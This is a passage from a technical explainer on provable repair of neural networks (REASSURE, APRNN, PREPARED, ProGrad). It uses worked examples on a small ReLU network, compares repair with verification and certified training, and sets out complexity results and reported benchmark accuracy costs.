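Strict locality also limits how much one repair can fix. When Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits with REASSURE, accuracy on other foggy digits didn't improve. A lookup table that stores the 100 correct answers achieved the same result in under a second, while REASSURE took at least eight minutes. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that in its tests on controllers, REASSURE enforced the constraints in the repaired regions but made the network perform significantly worse there.

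### APRNN: making the network linear where it matters

APRNN, the tool of Tao and colleagues, changes only existing parameters. It takes each input set as a list of vertices and covers every point between them. Correcting the vertices alone isn't enough, because the output can still leave the permitted range between them. APRNN therefore also forces the network to be linear on the whole set. In its basic form it works like this:

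1. The user picks a layer. The weights of that layer may change, and so may the biases of that layer and all later ones. No unknown multiplies another, so the outputs stay linear in the unknowns as long as no ReLU switches.
2. APRNN picks a reference point for each input set, runs the original network on it and records which ReLUs are active.
3. For every vertex of the set, it requires each ReLU to be in the recorded state. Each such requirement is a linear inequality in the new parameters.
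4. It requires the output at every vertex to be a permitted one.
5. A linear program finds the smallest change that satisfies all these conditions. APRNN counts changes in the outputs at the vertices as well as changes in the parameters, but the example below counts only the parameters.

If each ReLU in the repaired network has the same state at all vertices of the set, it has that state throughout the set. The network is then linear on the whole set, so correct outputs at the vertices guarantee correct outputs everywhere in it.

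For the small network, let the incoming weights w₁ and w₂, the biases b₁ and b₂ of the two hidden nodes, and an output bias c change. They start at 1, 1, 0, −1 and 0. The second node is inactive at 0.5 and active at 1.5, so APRNN has to change its state at one end or split the interval:

| Input sets | Reference points | Repaired function on [0.5, 1.5] | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1.5] | 0.5 | −0.4x − 0.2 | 1.133 |
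| [0.5, 1.5] | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5] | 0.5 and 1.5 | −0.8x up to 1, then 0.2x − 1 | 0.2 |

With a reference point of 0.5, the second node must be inactive everywhere, so w₂ drops to 2/3. The output is then a single sloping line, and to fit it in the band, w₁ drops to 0.4 and c to −0.2. With a reference point of 1.5, raising b₂ to −0.5 keeps both nodes active, and their slopes cancel. Splitting the interval at 1 keeps the bend where it was, and changing only w₁, to 0.8, is enough.

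No repair of these parameters can be smaller than 0.2, because the output at x = 1 has to rise by 0.2 and changing any one of the five parameters by 1 moves that output by at most 1. The user's choice of input sets and reference points can therefore make a repair more than five times as large as necessary.

APRNN can also edit the weights of several layers, in stages. Before it edits a late layer, all earlier layers must be linear on every input set. It therefore solves a series of linear programs that adjust one block of layers after another until each is linear, without constraining the network's output. A final linear program then corrects the outputs. On the small network, the first stage could lower w₂ to 2/3, and the second could change the first outgoing weight to −0.4 and the output bias to −0.2. For the rotated digits, APRNN used eight such stages on a nine-layer network and repaired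 the full specification in 59 seconds.

The method also scales to large networks if the specification has few vertices. Tao and colleagues used it to repair two image classifiers, with 60 and 144 million parameters, correcting 50 misclassified photographs at a time. Each repair took about half an hour to an hour. The decoupled method ran out of memory on both classifiers.

APRNN's most complete guarantee is for a collision-avoidance network. The valid input space of five safety properties was divided into boxes and each box into 120 simplices (the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles), 27,600 in all. APRNN repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds. The proof covers full five-dimensional volumes, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair covered ten flat slices.

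If APRNN finds no solution, a repair may still exist, and a different reference point or smaller input sets might produce one. In the three-point example where REASSURE fails, APRNN also fails if its reference points keep all three points in one linear region. Tao and colleagues found a repair for their own version of that example by choosing different reference points.

### PREPARED: bounds that depend on the new parameters

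APRNN avoids listing linear regions but still needs the vertices of the input set. For local robustness of an image, this set is a box with too many vertices to enumerate. PREPARED, which Tao and Thakur introduced in 2024, instead computes a lower and an upper bound for each node. It does this as in interval bound propagation, but writes the bounds as linear constraints in the unknown parameters. It then uses a linear program to look for the smallest parameter change that brings the output bounds into the permitted set.

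Start with one product x·w, where x can be anything between two known numbers l and u, and w is a weight the program may choose. For any particular w, the product is a straight line in x, so it is largest at one of the two ends. The largest value is therefore max(l·w, u·w), and the program can express an upper bound U with two linear constraints:

U ≥ l·w and U ≥ u·w.

The lower bound L needs

L ≤ l·w and L ≤ u·w.

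These constraints work for positive and negative w, so they can be written before the sign of w is known. They are also exact. With x in [0.5, 1.5] and w = −1, the smallest possible U is −0.5 and the largest possible L is −1.5, which are the true limits of wx. To bound a whole node, the program sums the bounds on the node's incoming products and adds the bias.

Next comes the ReLU. If its sum lies between L and U, its largest output is max(0, U). The program expresses the new upper bound U′ by

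U′ ≥ U and U′ ≥ 0,

which is again exact. The lower bound is harder. A valid lower bound L′ satisfies L′ ≤ L or L′ ≤ 0, and a linear program can't express "or". PREPARED instead sets

L′ = αL, with a fixed α between 0 and 1.

This bound is always sound, because αL is at most L when L is positive and at most 0 when L is negative. It is loose unless α is 1 when L is positive or 0 when L is negative.

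In the next layer, the bounds on the inputs are also unknowns. Multiplying them by unknown weights would produce quadratic terms, so PREPARED fixes those weights, for example at their original values. The linear program therefore solves for the weights of only the first edited layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. In a large network, the user can keep the linear program small by leaving the early layers unchanged and starting the edits near the end.

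### Why a verifier's bounds can't do this job

Verifiers already have good linear bounds for ReLUs, so it seems natural to reuse them. Tao and Thakur object that a verifier's bounds treat the network's parameters as constants. The triangle relaxation of the small network shows the problem. For the second node it gives

ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.5x − 0.25 on [0.5, 1.5].

The coefficients in the verifier's inequality come from the range of the node's sum, [−0.5, 0.5], which holds only for w₂ = 1 and b₂ = −1. If a repair raises b₂ to −0.5, the node outputs 0.5 at x = 1. The inequality no longer holds, because its upper bound at that point is 0.25.

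A range wide enough for all permitted changes makes the relaxation loose. If w₂ may lie anywhere in [0, 2] and b₂ anywhere in [−2, 0], the sum ranges over [−2, 3]. The triangle then allows an output of 1.2 when the sum is zero, although the true output is zero. Without limits on the parameters, the range is infinite and the relaxation is useless. Treating the ends of the range, l and u, as unknowns doesn't help either, because the slope of the triangle's upper edge, u/(u − l), would then be a ratio of unknowns.

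PREPARED's constraints hold for every choice of parameters, but its interval version, unlike the triangle relaxation, doesn't track how nodes that share an input are related. When the parameters are fixed, the interval version's bounds are no tighter than those of interval bound propagation, so interval bound propagation can certify any network that the interval version repairs.

### The relaxation on the small network

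For the small network, PREPARED may change the same five parameters as in the APRNN example. Let U₂ be the upper bound on the second node's output, so U₂ ≥ 0 and U₂ ≥ 1.5w₂ + b₂. The best constants are α = 1 for the first node and α = 0 for the second. In the relevant range of parameters, the two conditions on the output are

−(0.5w₁ + b₁) + U₂ + c ≤ −0.4,

−(1.5w₁ + b₁) + c ≥ −0.8.

Subtracting the second from the first gives w₁ + U₂ ≤ 0.4. In the original network this sum is 1 + 0.5. The cheapest way to reduce it is to lower w₂ to 2/3, which brings U₂ to zero, and w₁ to 0.4. The output bias c must then be −0.2. The total change is

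0.333 + 0.6 + 0.2 ≈ 1.133,

compared with the 0.2 that is really needed. Setting α = 0 for the first node as well raises the total to 1.467, so poor constants make the repair larger still.

The repaired function is −0.4x − 0.2 on [0.5, 1.5], as in the first row of the APRNN table. It is correct, but the bend has moved out of the interval. PREPARED rejects the smaller repair, which keeps the bend, because that repair's interval bounds, [−1.2, 0.1], are too wide. Certified training with interval bounds flattened the small network for the same reason. PREPARED at least searches for the smallest change that makes the intervals fit, but this is a relaxed problem, and a much smaller change can be enough to repair the network itself.

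PREPARED can also fail to find a repair that exists. Suppose only w₁, w₂ and b₂ may change. Proving the upper limit of −0.4 requires a lower bound of at least 0.4 on the first node's output. Since x triples from 0.5 to 1.5, the node's upper bound is then at least 1.2. The output can stay above −0.8 only if the second node always adds at least 0.4. But that raises the output's upper bound, which requires a larger w₁, and so on. The program has no solution for any α, yet changing w₁ to 0.8 meets the specification. A failure of PREPARED therefore doesn't prove that no repair exists, whereas a "no repair" answer from the decoupled method does prove it for the chosen layer of the decoupled network.

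### What PREPARED has achieved

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on specifications from the 2022 verification competition that the networks violated. It repaired all 423 cases that involved a single specification, each in at most 45 seconds. The better of two other methods, which alternated between editing and verifying, repaired 185 within ten minutes per case. When a network had to meet all its specifications at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases.

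The test on single specifications shows that PREPARED is fast, but its perfect score doesn't show that the repaired networks are still useful. In an ordinary feed-forward network, PREPARED's linear program always has a solution for one region if at least one output is permitted there. The program can set the weights of the first edited layer and all hidden biases to zero, then choose a permitted output as the output bias. The resulting network gives the same answer to every input. PREPARED minimises the change, so it will usually find a better repair, but the benchmarks included no data for measuring accuracy.

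Its results on image classifiers are stronger evidence. Each network had to be made correct and locally robust on 50 foggy images that it had misclassified. PREPARED succeeded on all 50 for a CIFAR-10 network with 17.2 million parameters in 88 seconds, and on all 50 for a TinyImageNet network with 51.9 million in 11 minutes. APRNN, which can't enumerate the vertices of the perturbation boxes around these images, made the networks robust on only 5 and 12 images. The perturbations were small, at most 0.5/255 and 1/255 per pixel. Fine-tuning with certified-training losses and a verifier also succeeded on all 50 images in both cases, so the methods also need to be compared on how much accuracy they preserve.

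PREPARED also works on transformers, the architecture behind language models. On a 12-layer network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, it raised the number of provably robust sentences from 60 to all 66. Robust here means that the classification stays the same when each number representing the sentence changes by at most 0.0001, which is a much weaker requirement than robustness to rewording.

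### ProGrad: guarantees about gradients

Some specifications concern how fast a network's output changes with each input value, rather than the output itself. The gradient of the output with respect to the input gives these rates. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) introduces ProGrad, which changes a network's parameters so that its gradients at chosen inputs satisfy linear constraints.

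ProGrad adopts APRNN's idea of fixing the state of each ReLU. The gradient is then a product of weight matrices, so it depends linearly on the weights if only one layer's weights can change. In the small network, the gradient at x = 0.5 is −w₁, because only the first node is active there. To bring the slope there between −0.5 and 0, ProGrad would lower w₁ to 0.5 and keep the second node inactive. This would also change the output at x = 0.5 from −0.5 to −0.25, because the constraint covers only the slope.

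The largest networks ProGrad edited are two language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The constraints concern integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each word or word fragment (token) contributed to an answer. It averages the gradients along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. In practice, it averages over a finite number of points on the path.

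The experiments used training sentences whose sentiment the small model misclassified but a larger model of the same family classified correctly. ProGrad had to bring the small model's token scores for the correct answer close to the larger model's, after rescaling both to a common range. Each token's score could differ by at most 0.05 with 100 sentences and 0.1 with 200. ProGrad met every constraint in 9 to 10 minutes for Llama and 28 to 32 minutes for Qwen. Fine-tuning satisfied at most 67% of the constraints in any of the four experiments.

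The guarantee therefore covers only token scores on the 100 or 200 chosen sentences. It doesn't cover other sentences, including rewordings of the chosen ones, or, as the constraints are stated, the answers to the chosen sentences. On separate validation sentences, Llama's accuracy barely changed, from 60.55% to 60.67% with 100 edited sentences and 59.63% with 200. Qwen's rose from 85.89% to about 88% in both cases. If the larger model's scores captured how it reaches its answers, one might expect matching them to have made Llama much better at the task.

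ProGrad handles only finitely many inputs. Tao and Thakur suggest extending it to whole regions with ideas from APRNN and PREPARED.

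## What each problem holds fixed, seeks and promises

Certified training and PREPARED both flattened the small network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) until its interval bounds fitted inside the permitted band. The resulting functions look alike, and the same simple verifier can certify both. But the two methods solve different problems, and verification solves another:

- *Verification*: given θ, P and Q, decide whether N(x; θ) lies in Q for all x in P.
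- *Certified training*: given labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a region Pᵢ around each, choose θ to minimise the average bound (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ_cert(θ; Pᵢ, yᵢ).
- *Provable repair*: given θ, P and Q, choose θ′ to minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖, subject to N(x; θ′) lying in Q for all x in P.

Here ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the size of the change, for example the sum of the absolute changes in all parameters.

The requirement "for all x in P" is part of the question in verification and a condition that θ′ must meet in repair. Certified training replaces it with a loss to minimize, so a network with poor bounds on some images is a worse result but still acceptable.

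*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) treats repair as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each input in P. Checking whether a candidate θ′ satisfies them all is a verification problem, so a verifier can check any proposed repair, whatever method produced it.

| | Verification | Certified training | Provable repair |
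|---|---|---|---|
| Given | A network and a specification | An architecture, labelled examples and a radius | A network and a specification it violates |
| Sought | A proof or a counterexample | Parameters with a low average bound on the worst-case loss | The nearest parameters that meet the specification |
| What holds on exit | The verdict, if it is "holds" or "violated" | Nothing until a verifier has checked the network | The specification, for every input in P |
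| Data needed | None beyond the specification | A full training set | Usually none beyond the specification |
| Meaning of failure | "Unknown" says nothing about the network | Low certified accuracy can come from the network or from a weak verifier | From an exact method, no permitted change works; from a relaxed one, a repair may still exist |

### Three tests for classifying a method

Three questions separate the families:

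1. Do the parameters change? If not, the method is verification.
2. Must the result stay close to an existing network? Repair requires this, and certified training doesn't.
3. Is the specification a condition of success or a quantity that someone measures afterwards? A repair that gets one input in P wrong has failed. Certified training succeeds to a degree, which certified accuracy measures.

These questions are about the problem, so the answers don't depend on the software used to solve it. Goldberger and colleagues used an ordinary verifier to search for weight changes, which is repair because the parameters change. Applying a certified-training loss to a finished network is still certified training, because nothing in the loss keeps the new parameters near the old ones.

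Some methods fall outside all three families. Adversarial training holds fixed, seeks and promises the same things as certified training. The only difference is that its loss has no provable bounds. DeepSaDe, which Tao and Thakur describe, uses a solver during training to guarantee a constraint by editing the last layer. It succeeds only if the network meets the specification, but there is no earlier network to stay close to. With this guarantee, training can take 500 times as long as with an ordinary penalty in the loss.

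"Close" is the hardest word to define. Most repair methods measure it as the distance between parameters, but Fu and Li object that limiting a change to a few weights or one layer doesn't limit how much the network's behaviour changes. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) makes the same objection with an example in which raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects the faulty point. The change is tiny in absolute terms but doubles the weight, and the network can behave very differently on other inputs. Its method therefore minimises the original training loss instead of parameter distance, subject to the specification.

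That choice requires training data and removes the old parameters from the problem. If the goal is the lowest training loss among all networks that meet the specification, the best answer does not depend on where the search starts. Repair then differs from constrained training only in its starting point. Boetius and colleagues allow both measures in their definition of repair, so readers have to check which one a particular method uses.

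### A perfectly robust and useless classifier

An image classifier for ten equally common classes labels every image a cat if all weights into its output layer are zero and "cat" has the largest output bias. This network is perfectly robust in the sense that no change to an image can alter its label, but it is wrong on 90% of images. Interval bounds immediately prove its robustness for any radius.

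A verifier that returns "holds" here is correct, because the specification requires only a constant label. If the specification requires the *correct* label, the network satisfies it on the cat images and violates it on all the others. Its certified accuracy is then 10%, which is why researchers report certified accuracy rather than the share of images with a stable label.

A training loss must account for accuracy as well as robustness. If it penalised only possible changes of label, the cat classifier would be a perfect solution. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define robustness at an input by a constant label, and note that the search for robust parameters usually also requires a minimum accuracy. Certified training encourages accuracy by including the correct label yᵢ in each loss term. For example, a network that gives all ten classes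 equal scores has a cross-entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.30 on every image, far from the ideal of zero.

Even though the interval loss uses the label, it can still favor constant networks. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly throughout its region, but the interval lower bounds on the nine score differences are all −1. Its loss on this image is log(1 + 9e) ≈ 3.24, which is higher than the loss of a network that has learned nothing and gives every class the same score. This is consistent with the low standard accuracy of networks trained at large radii, where intervals are wide.

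Suppose the classifier to be repaired mislabels one photograph of a cat, and the specification requires the label "cat" for every image within a small distance of that photograph. A classifier that labels every image "cat" meets this specification. Only the minimisation of ‖θ′ − θ‖ in the formal statement favours a repair closer to the original network.

### Why minimal repair is at least as hard as verification

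Exact minimal repair can't be easier than verification, because a program that always finds the smallest repair could also be used as a verifier. If a network already meets its specification, the smallest change to its parameters is zero. If it doesn't, leaving the parameters alone isn't a repair, so the change is greater than zero. Running the program once therefore shows whether the network meets the specification.

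The argument still works if the repair may change only one layer, or even a single bias, because making no change is always allowed. If no permitted change works, the program reports failure, which also shows that the original network violates the specification. Goldberger and colleagues note the easy half of the argument, that a modification problem is trivial if the original network already has the required property.

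The argument does not apply to methods, such as PREPARED, that find a correct but larger change than necessary. On [0.5, 1.5], the small network's outputs lie between −1 and −0.5, so it already meets the specification −1 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4. However, its interval bounds are [−1.5, 0], and PREPARED accepts only networks whose interval bounds meet the specification. With the same five adjustable parameters and the same constants as before, it would lower the incoming weights of the two nodes to 0.6 and 2/3 and the output bias to −0.1, a total change of about 0.83 to a network that needed none. It therefore makes sense to run a complete verifier first and edit the network only if the verifier finds a violation.

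### How hard the problems are in theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the effort of solving them grows in the worst case. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes". For ReLU networks, whether some input in P violates the specification is one of these questions, with a counterexample as the evidence. Katz and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest in NP. Marro and Lombardi showed that it remains NP-complete even if the specification is only local robustness.

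Verification is the opposite problem of deciding whether *every* input complies, which makes it co-NP-complete. A violating input is quick to check and proves that the answer is "no", but a "yes" may need a very long proof, such as an enormous branch-and-bound tree. Most researchers believe no algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

Repair adds a search over networks to the question: *is there* a θ′ near θ such that *for all* x in P the output is permitted? Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ if a computer can quickly check any particular pair of θ′ and x. If a widely believed conjecture holds, the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ would stay hard even for a computer that could answer every NP question instantly. For repair, this would mean that even an instant verifier wouldn't make the search easy, because there are too many candidate networks to try.

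In a September 2026 preprint, Wurm shows that repair on a finite parameter grid, with at most k changes, is in Σ₂ᵖ. The proof is that once the changed parameters and their new values are written down, one verification problem remains. Setting k = 0 forbids all changes and leaves only verification, so Wurm's problem is also at least as hard as verification. It is conjectured to be as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

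Marro and Lombardi proved that a related problem, finding parameters that make a ReLU classifier robust at just one input, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The cat classifier, which is robust everywhere and takes no effort to find, doesn't contradict this. In their proof, the adjustable parameters can only be zeros and ones that fill in part of a fixed logical formula, so they can't be used to switch off the output layer. The result supports Wurm's conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the two problems differ in several details, including whether inputs have finite precision.

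With continuous parameters, Wurm places repair in the class ∃∀ℝ. The name stands for "there exist real numbers such that for all real numbers", followed by conditions that can include polynomials, which arise here because unknown weights in different layers multiply each other. For example, suppose the network v·ReLU(w·x) has v = w = 1 and must be repaired to output at least 2 at x = 1. The new weights must satisfy v·w ≥ 2, and the smallest total change sets both to √2. No fraction or finite decimal equals √2, so nobody can check this repair by writing out its weights in that form, as they could with values from a grid.

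Wurm separates the effect of these products from that of the ReLUs. In a network without activation functions, verification with fixed weights is a linear program. If the weights can vary within small intervals, deciding whether some choice of weights and input gives a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem stays that hard even if the intervals shrink as the network grows. The proof uses weights that appear in two places, as in convolutional layers, and the case in which each weight appears only once is open.

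All these results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi say they didn't consider how likely such networks are in practice when choosing them. Verification is co-NP-complete, yet the winner of the 2026 competition solved 94% of the instances. Marro and Lombardi argue that the gap between the two complexity classes helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. That is plausible, but a defence can also fail because its designers tested it badly, and the theorem doesn't show which explanation applies.

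### How some repair tools still run in polynomial time

Fast repair tools don't contradict these results, because each solves an easier problem. The point repair of Sotoudeh and Thakur finds an exact minimum, but it changes only one layer of a decoupled network and covers only a finite list of inputs, so it doesn't have to satisfy a condition at every point in a continuous region.

Their region repair is also exact, but it can take exponential time. This isn't just a weakness of their algorithm, because a method that always found the smallest region repair in polynomial time could also verify every ReLU network in polynomial time. The decoupled network starts out computing the same function as the original, so its smallest repair is zero exactly when the original complies.

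APRNN and PREPARED keep the architecture but give up exactness. APRNN considers only repairs that keep ReLU states fixed on each input set, and PREPARED considers only repairs it can prove using its own bounds. Tao and Thakur describe PREPARED as relaxing an NP-hard problem to a linear program.

In a paper on repair, "minimal" can therefore mean the smallest change to one layer, the smallest change for a given choice of ReLU states, or the smallest change that a particular relaxation can prove correct. Each of these may be larger than the smallest change that would repair the network.

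### Why rounding the repaired parameters changes the problem

Repair tools usually search over continuous values, but many deployed networks store each parameter in a few bits. Wurm argues that rounding is "not a detail of implementation but a change of problem", because it replaces a search over real numbers with one over a grid. This rounding affects the stored parameters and is in addition to the rounding errors a computer makes when running the network.

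The small network shows what can go wrong. Its outputs must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5], and the smallest total change that achieves this is 0.2. Two different repairs have this size. One lowers the first node's incoming weight from 1 to 0.8, and the other raises the second node's bias from −1 to −0.8. Now suppose that the device can store only multiples of 0.25:

- The weight 0.8 rounds to 0.75. The output at x = 0.5 becomes −0.375, which is above the limit of −0.4, so the rounded network fails.
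- The bias −0.8 rounds to −0.75. The output falls from −0.5 at x = 0.5 to −0.75 at x = 0.75 and then stays level, so the rounded network meets the specification.

A continuous solver may return either repair, since both have the same size. If it returns the weight change, rounding up doesn't help either, because that restores the original weight of 1. Someone who tried only the two rounded weights might conclude that the device can't store a correct network, although changing the bias by one grid step is enough.

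Solving for a slightly narrower band protects less against rounding to the grid than against floating-point error, because one grid step is more than half the band's width. The owner should therefore run a verifier on the rounded network. If the check fails, only a search over the grid can show whether a storable repair exists.

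## What repair costs elsewhere in the network

A provable repair guarantees correct behaviour on the inputs in its specification, but not on others. Nobody can write a specification for everything an image classifier should still get right, so researchers use test images to measure how much accuracy the repair loses.

### Efficacy, generalisation and drawdown

Let acc(N, S) be the share of a set S of labelled inputs that the original network N classifies correctly, and acc(N′, S) the share for the repaired network N′. Sotoudeh and Thakur and Tao and colleagues measure a repair in three ways:

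- *Efficacy* is the share of the edit set on which N′ meets the specification. The edit set contains the inputs, or regions around inputs, that the repair must correct, so a provable repair must reach 100%.
- *Generalisation* is acc(N′, S) − acc(N, S) on inputs that resemble the edit set but don't belong to it, such as other foggy images.
- *Drawdown* is acc(N, S) − acc(N′, S) on inputs unlike the edit set, usually the ordinary test images. It measures how much the network has forgotten.

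Drawdown is a net figure. A drawdown of 3 points can mean that the repair made the classifications of 3% of the images wrong and corrected none, or that it made 10% wrong and corrected 7%.

For local robustness, efficacy is certified accuracy measured on the edit set instead of the test set. The edit set consists of images chosen because the network fails on them, and the repair needs to correct every one. Even a network with high certified accuracy can fail on all the images in an edit set of 50. The test set is a sample meant to represent future images, so a certified accuracy of 76% estimates how often a verifier would succeed on a new image. A repaired network can therefore have full efficacy on the 50 edit images and almost any certified accuracy.

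### The 2021 comparison with fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their repair method with two kinds of fine-tuning. The first adjusts all parameters until the network classifies every image in the edit set correctly. The second adjusts only one layer, penalises large changes, and stops when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the edit set begins to fall.

For SqueezeNet, the edit set contained up to 752 of the difficult photographs. About 500 ordinary photographs from the same nine classes measured the drawdown, shown here in percentage points:

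| Photographs in the edit set | Provable repair, best layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

The cautious version lost no accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it never got more than 28% of the edit set right.

These figures make provable repair look somewhat better than it is, because the "best layer" is the one with the lowest drawdown on the same 500 photographs, and repairs to early layers did much more damage. Repairing the best layer on all 752 photographs took eight and a half minutes, compared with 82 to 153 minutes for fine-tuning, but trying every layer in turn to find the best one took more than four hours. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest starting with the later layers, which would avoid most of that work.

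On foggy digits, the results of fine-tuning depended on the learning rate. For the largest edit set, 100 lines from a clear image to a foggy one, fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.05 lost 31.4 points of accuracy on clear digits. With a rate of 0.01, it lost 3.2 points and gained 60 on other foggy digits, in less than two seconds. Provable repair of the second layer lost 2.4 points and gained 42.9, and repair of the third lost 5.9 and gained 46. Well-tuned fine-tuning generalised better here with a similar loss on clear digits, but it gave no guarantee for whole lines. With only ten lines, repair of the second layer did better than well-tuned fine-tuning on both clear and other foggy digits.

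The collision-avoidance network gave the clearest result in favour of repair. Repair caused no errors on 5,466 inputs that the network had previously handled correctly, whereas fine-tuning caused 650. Fine-tuning did slightly better on similar faulty inputs, leaving 216 wrong compared with 290 for repair.

### Why drawdown varies so much

Later methods reduced drawdown on some networks, but not all. When Tao and colleagues repaired three digit classifiers on 100 foggy images, APRNN lowered accuracy on clear digits by 1.3 to 2.7 points, while the decoupled method lowered it by 2.1 to 9.6. APRNN also generalised better on all three classifiers. On two large photograph classifiers, correcting 50 images lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

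Those networks use ReLUs, but Tao and colleagues also repaired digit classifiers that use GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models. Correcting one foggy image lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, correcting ten lowered it by 13, and correcting a hundred lowered it by 42. This is probably because APRNN needs every affected node to operate on a straight piece of its activation function. A ReLU is straight almost everywhere, but GELU curves around zero, so the repair has to push many nodes a long way to reach a straight piece.

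A small percentage can still matter for safety. Tao and colleagues used APRNN to correct the collision-avoidance network on 24 boxes of inputs, then checked the repaired network on 284 million inputs outside those boxes where the original had been safe. The repaired network violated a safety property on 0.60% of them, or about 1.7 million. Their repair of the whole valid input space avoids this problem because the guarantee for those properties covers every valid input.

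### Certified-training losses as repair tools

In 2024, Tao and Thakur compared certified training and repair directly by starting both from the same networks and the same faulty images. They used two image classifiers from the paper that introduced SABR, a certified training method, so both networks were already fairly easy to verify. Each network had to become correct and locally robust on 50 foggy images that it had misclassified.

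The certified-training methods SABR and STAPS don't guarantee this by themselves. Nor does DL2, which turns a logical specification into a penalty in the training loss. Tao and Thakur therefore put a verifier in the loop:

1. The method updates the parameters for one pass through the edit set.
2. An attack searches for violations. If it finds one, training continues.
3. Otherwise a complete verifier checks every image in the edit set. The loop ends if all the proofs succeed and continues if any fails.

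To protect the network's accuracy, they froze the batch normalisation layers and tried editing only the last few layers. They also penalised changes to the parameters and to the outputs at sampled points.

For CIFAR-10, no pixel could change by more than 0.5/255:

| Method | Edit set made robust | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Related foggy images correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
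| Before the edit | 0/50 | 79.24% | 75.77% | not reported | – |
| DL2 | 50/50 | 73.59% | 70.42% | 197/200 | 4,780 s |
| SABR | 50/50 | 57.10% | 52.72% | 200/200 | 38 s |
| STAPS | 50/50 | 57.38% | 54.26% | 197/200 | 15 s |
| APRNN | 5/50 | 78.96% | 75.14% | 113/200 | 20 s |
| PREPARED | 50/50 | 75.25% | 71.45% | 189/200 | 88 s |

For TinyImageNet, the limit was 1/255:

| Method | Edit set made robust | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Related foggy images correct | Time |
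|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0/50 | 28.85% | 20.46% | not reported | – |
| DL2 | 47/50 | 22.83% | 15.06% | 190/200 | stopped after 4 hours |
| SABR | 50/50 | 20.24% | 13.38% | 192/200 | 230 s |
| STAPS | 50/50 | 20.84% | 13.14% | 191/200 | 112 s |
| APRNN | 12/50 | 28.75% | 18.61% | 115/200 | 417 s |
| PREPARED | 50/50 | 28.16% | 16.80% | 149/200 | 663 s |

SABR and STAPS corrected the CIFAR-10 images quickly, but each lost about 22 points of standard accuracy, compared with 4 points for PREPARED. DL2 came close to PREPARED on both accuracy measures but took 54 times as long. APRNN preserved the most accuracy because it failed to make most of the images robust.

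The certified-training loss reduced certified accuracy by more than 20 points in this experiment, where it covered only 50 images. Only the added penalties limited the harm to the network's results on other images. Ordinary certified training on CIFAR-10 averages the loss over 50,000 images, so a change that worsens the results on many of them raises the loss. The experiment shows how these losses perform with very little data. An owner who still has the training set could add the foggy images and train on the combined set, which might preserve much more accuracy.

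SABR did best on the related foggy images, and on TinyImageNet it got 43 more of them right than PREPARED did. Tao and Thakur argue that this matters only if the network stays accurate in general, which is a reasonable objection given the 22-point loss in accuracy. The test is also narrow, because its 200 images are the same 50 photographs at four other levels of corruption. A network can therefore score well by learning those photographs without getting better at classifying foggy images in general.

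### How far to trust the comparison

Tao and Thakur compared their method, PREPARED, with baselines they built themselves, and they didn't release its code because of intellectual-property restrictions. They give no error bars on the grounds that PREPARED is deterministic, but the baselines' results can vary between runs.

The baselines were tuned seriously. The settings listed for SABR allow 1,296 combinations, and the search looked for the highest efficacy and then the best accuracy on validation images, so the 57% is unlikely to come from one careless choice. However, the selected learning rate, batch size and two other SABR settings are all at the ends of the ranges searched, which often means that better values lie outside those ranges.

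Tao and Thakur also don't say whether the repair loss used a radius of 2/255 or the required 0.5/255. They took SABR's remaining settings from the original CIFAR-10 training, which used 2/255. If the repair loss used 2/255 too, it trained the network for four times the required radius, which would lower accuracy.

In both of its final results, PREPARED changed only the last layer, while SABR and STAPS did best when they changed the last three. Better tuning probably wouldn't remove all of PREPARED's 18-point lead over them on CIFAR-10, but it could plausibly reverse the 1.7-point lead over DL2. The difference in speed between PREPARED and DL2 is much more certain.

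### Sentences and competition problems

The results on the sentiment classifier, a BERT network, support the same conclusion. SABR and STAPS can't handle this architecture, so PREPARED is compared only with DL2 and APRNN. At a perturbation size of 0.0001, PREPARED took 16 minutes to raise the number of provably robust sentences from 60 to 66, and standard accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. APRNN reached 61 in six seconds. DL2 ran for over three hours, and the number fell to 52. At 0.0005, PREPARED made all 26 sentences provably robust with 82.42% accuracy, and the other two methods each reached 23. The verifier is incomplete, so the DL2 and APRNN counts are lower bounds.

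On problems from the 2022 verification competition, PREPARED was again compared with DL2 and APRNN, both of which had a verifier in the loop. PREPARED solved all 423 single-specification problems, while DL2 solved 185 and APRNN 117. Of the 66 problems that combined all of a network's specifications, PREPARED solved 62, DL2 45 and APRNN 48.

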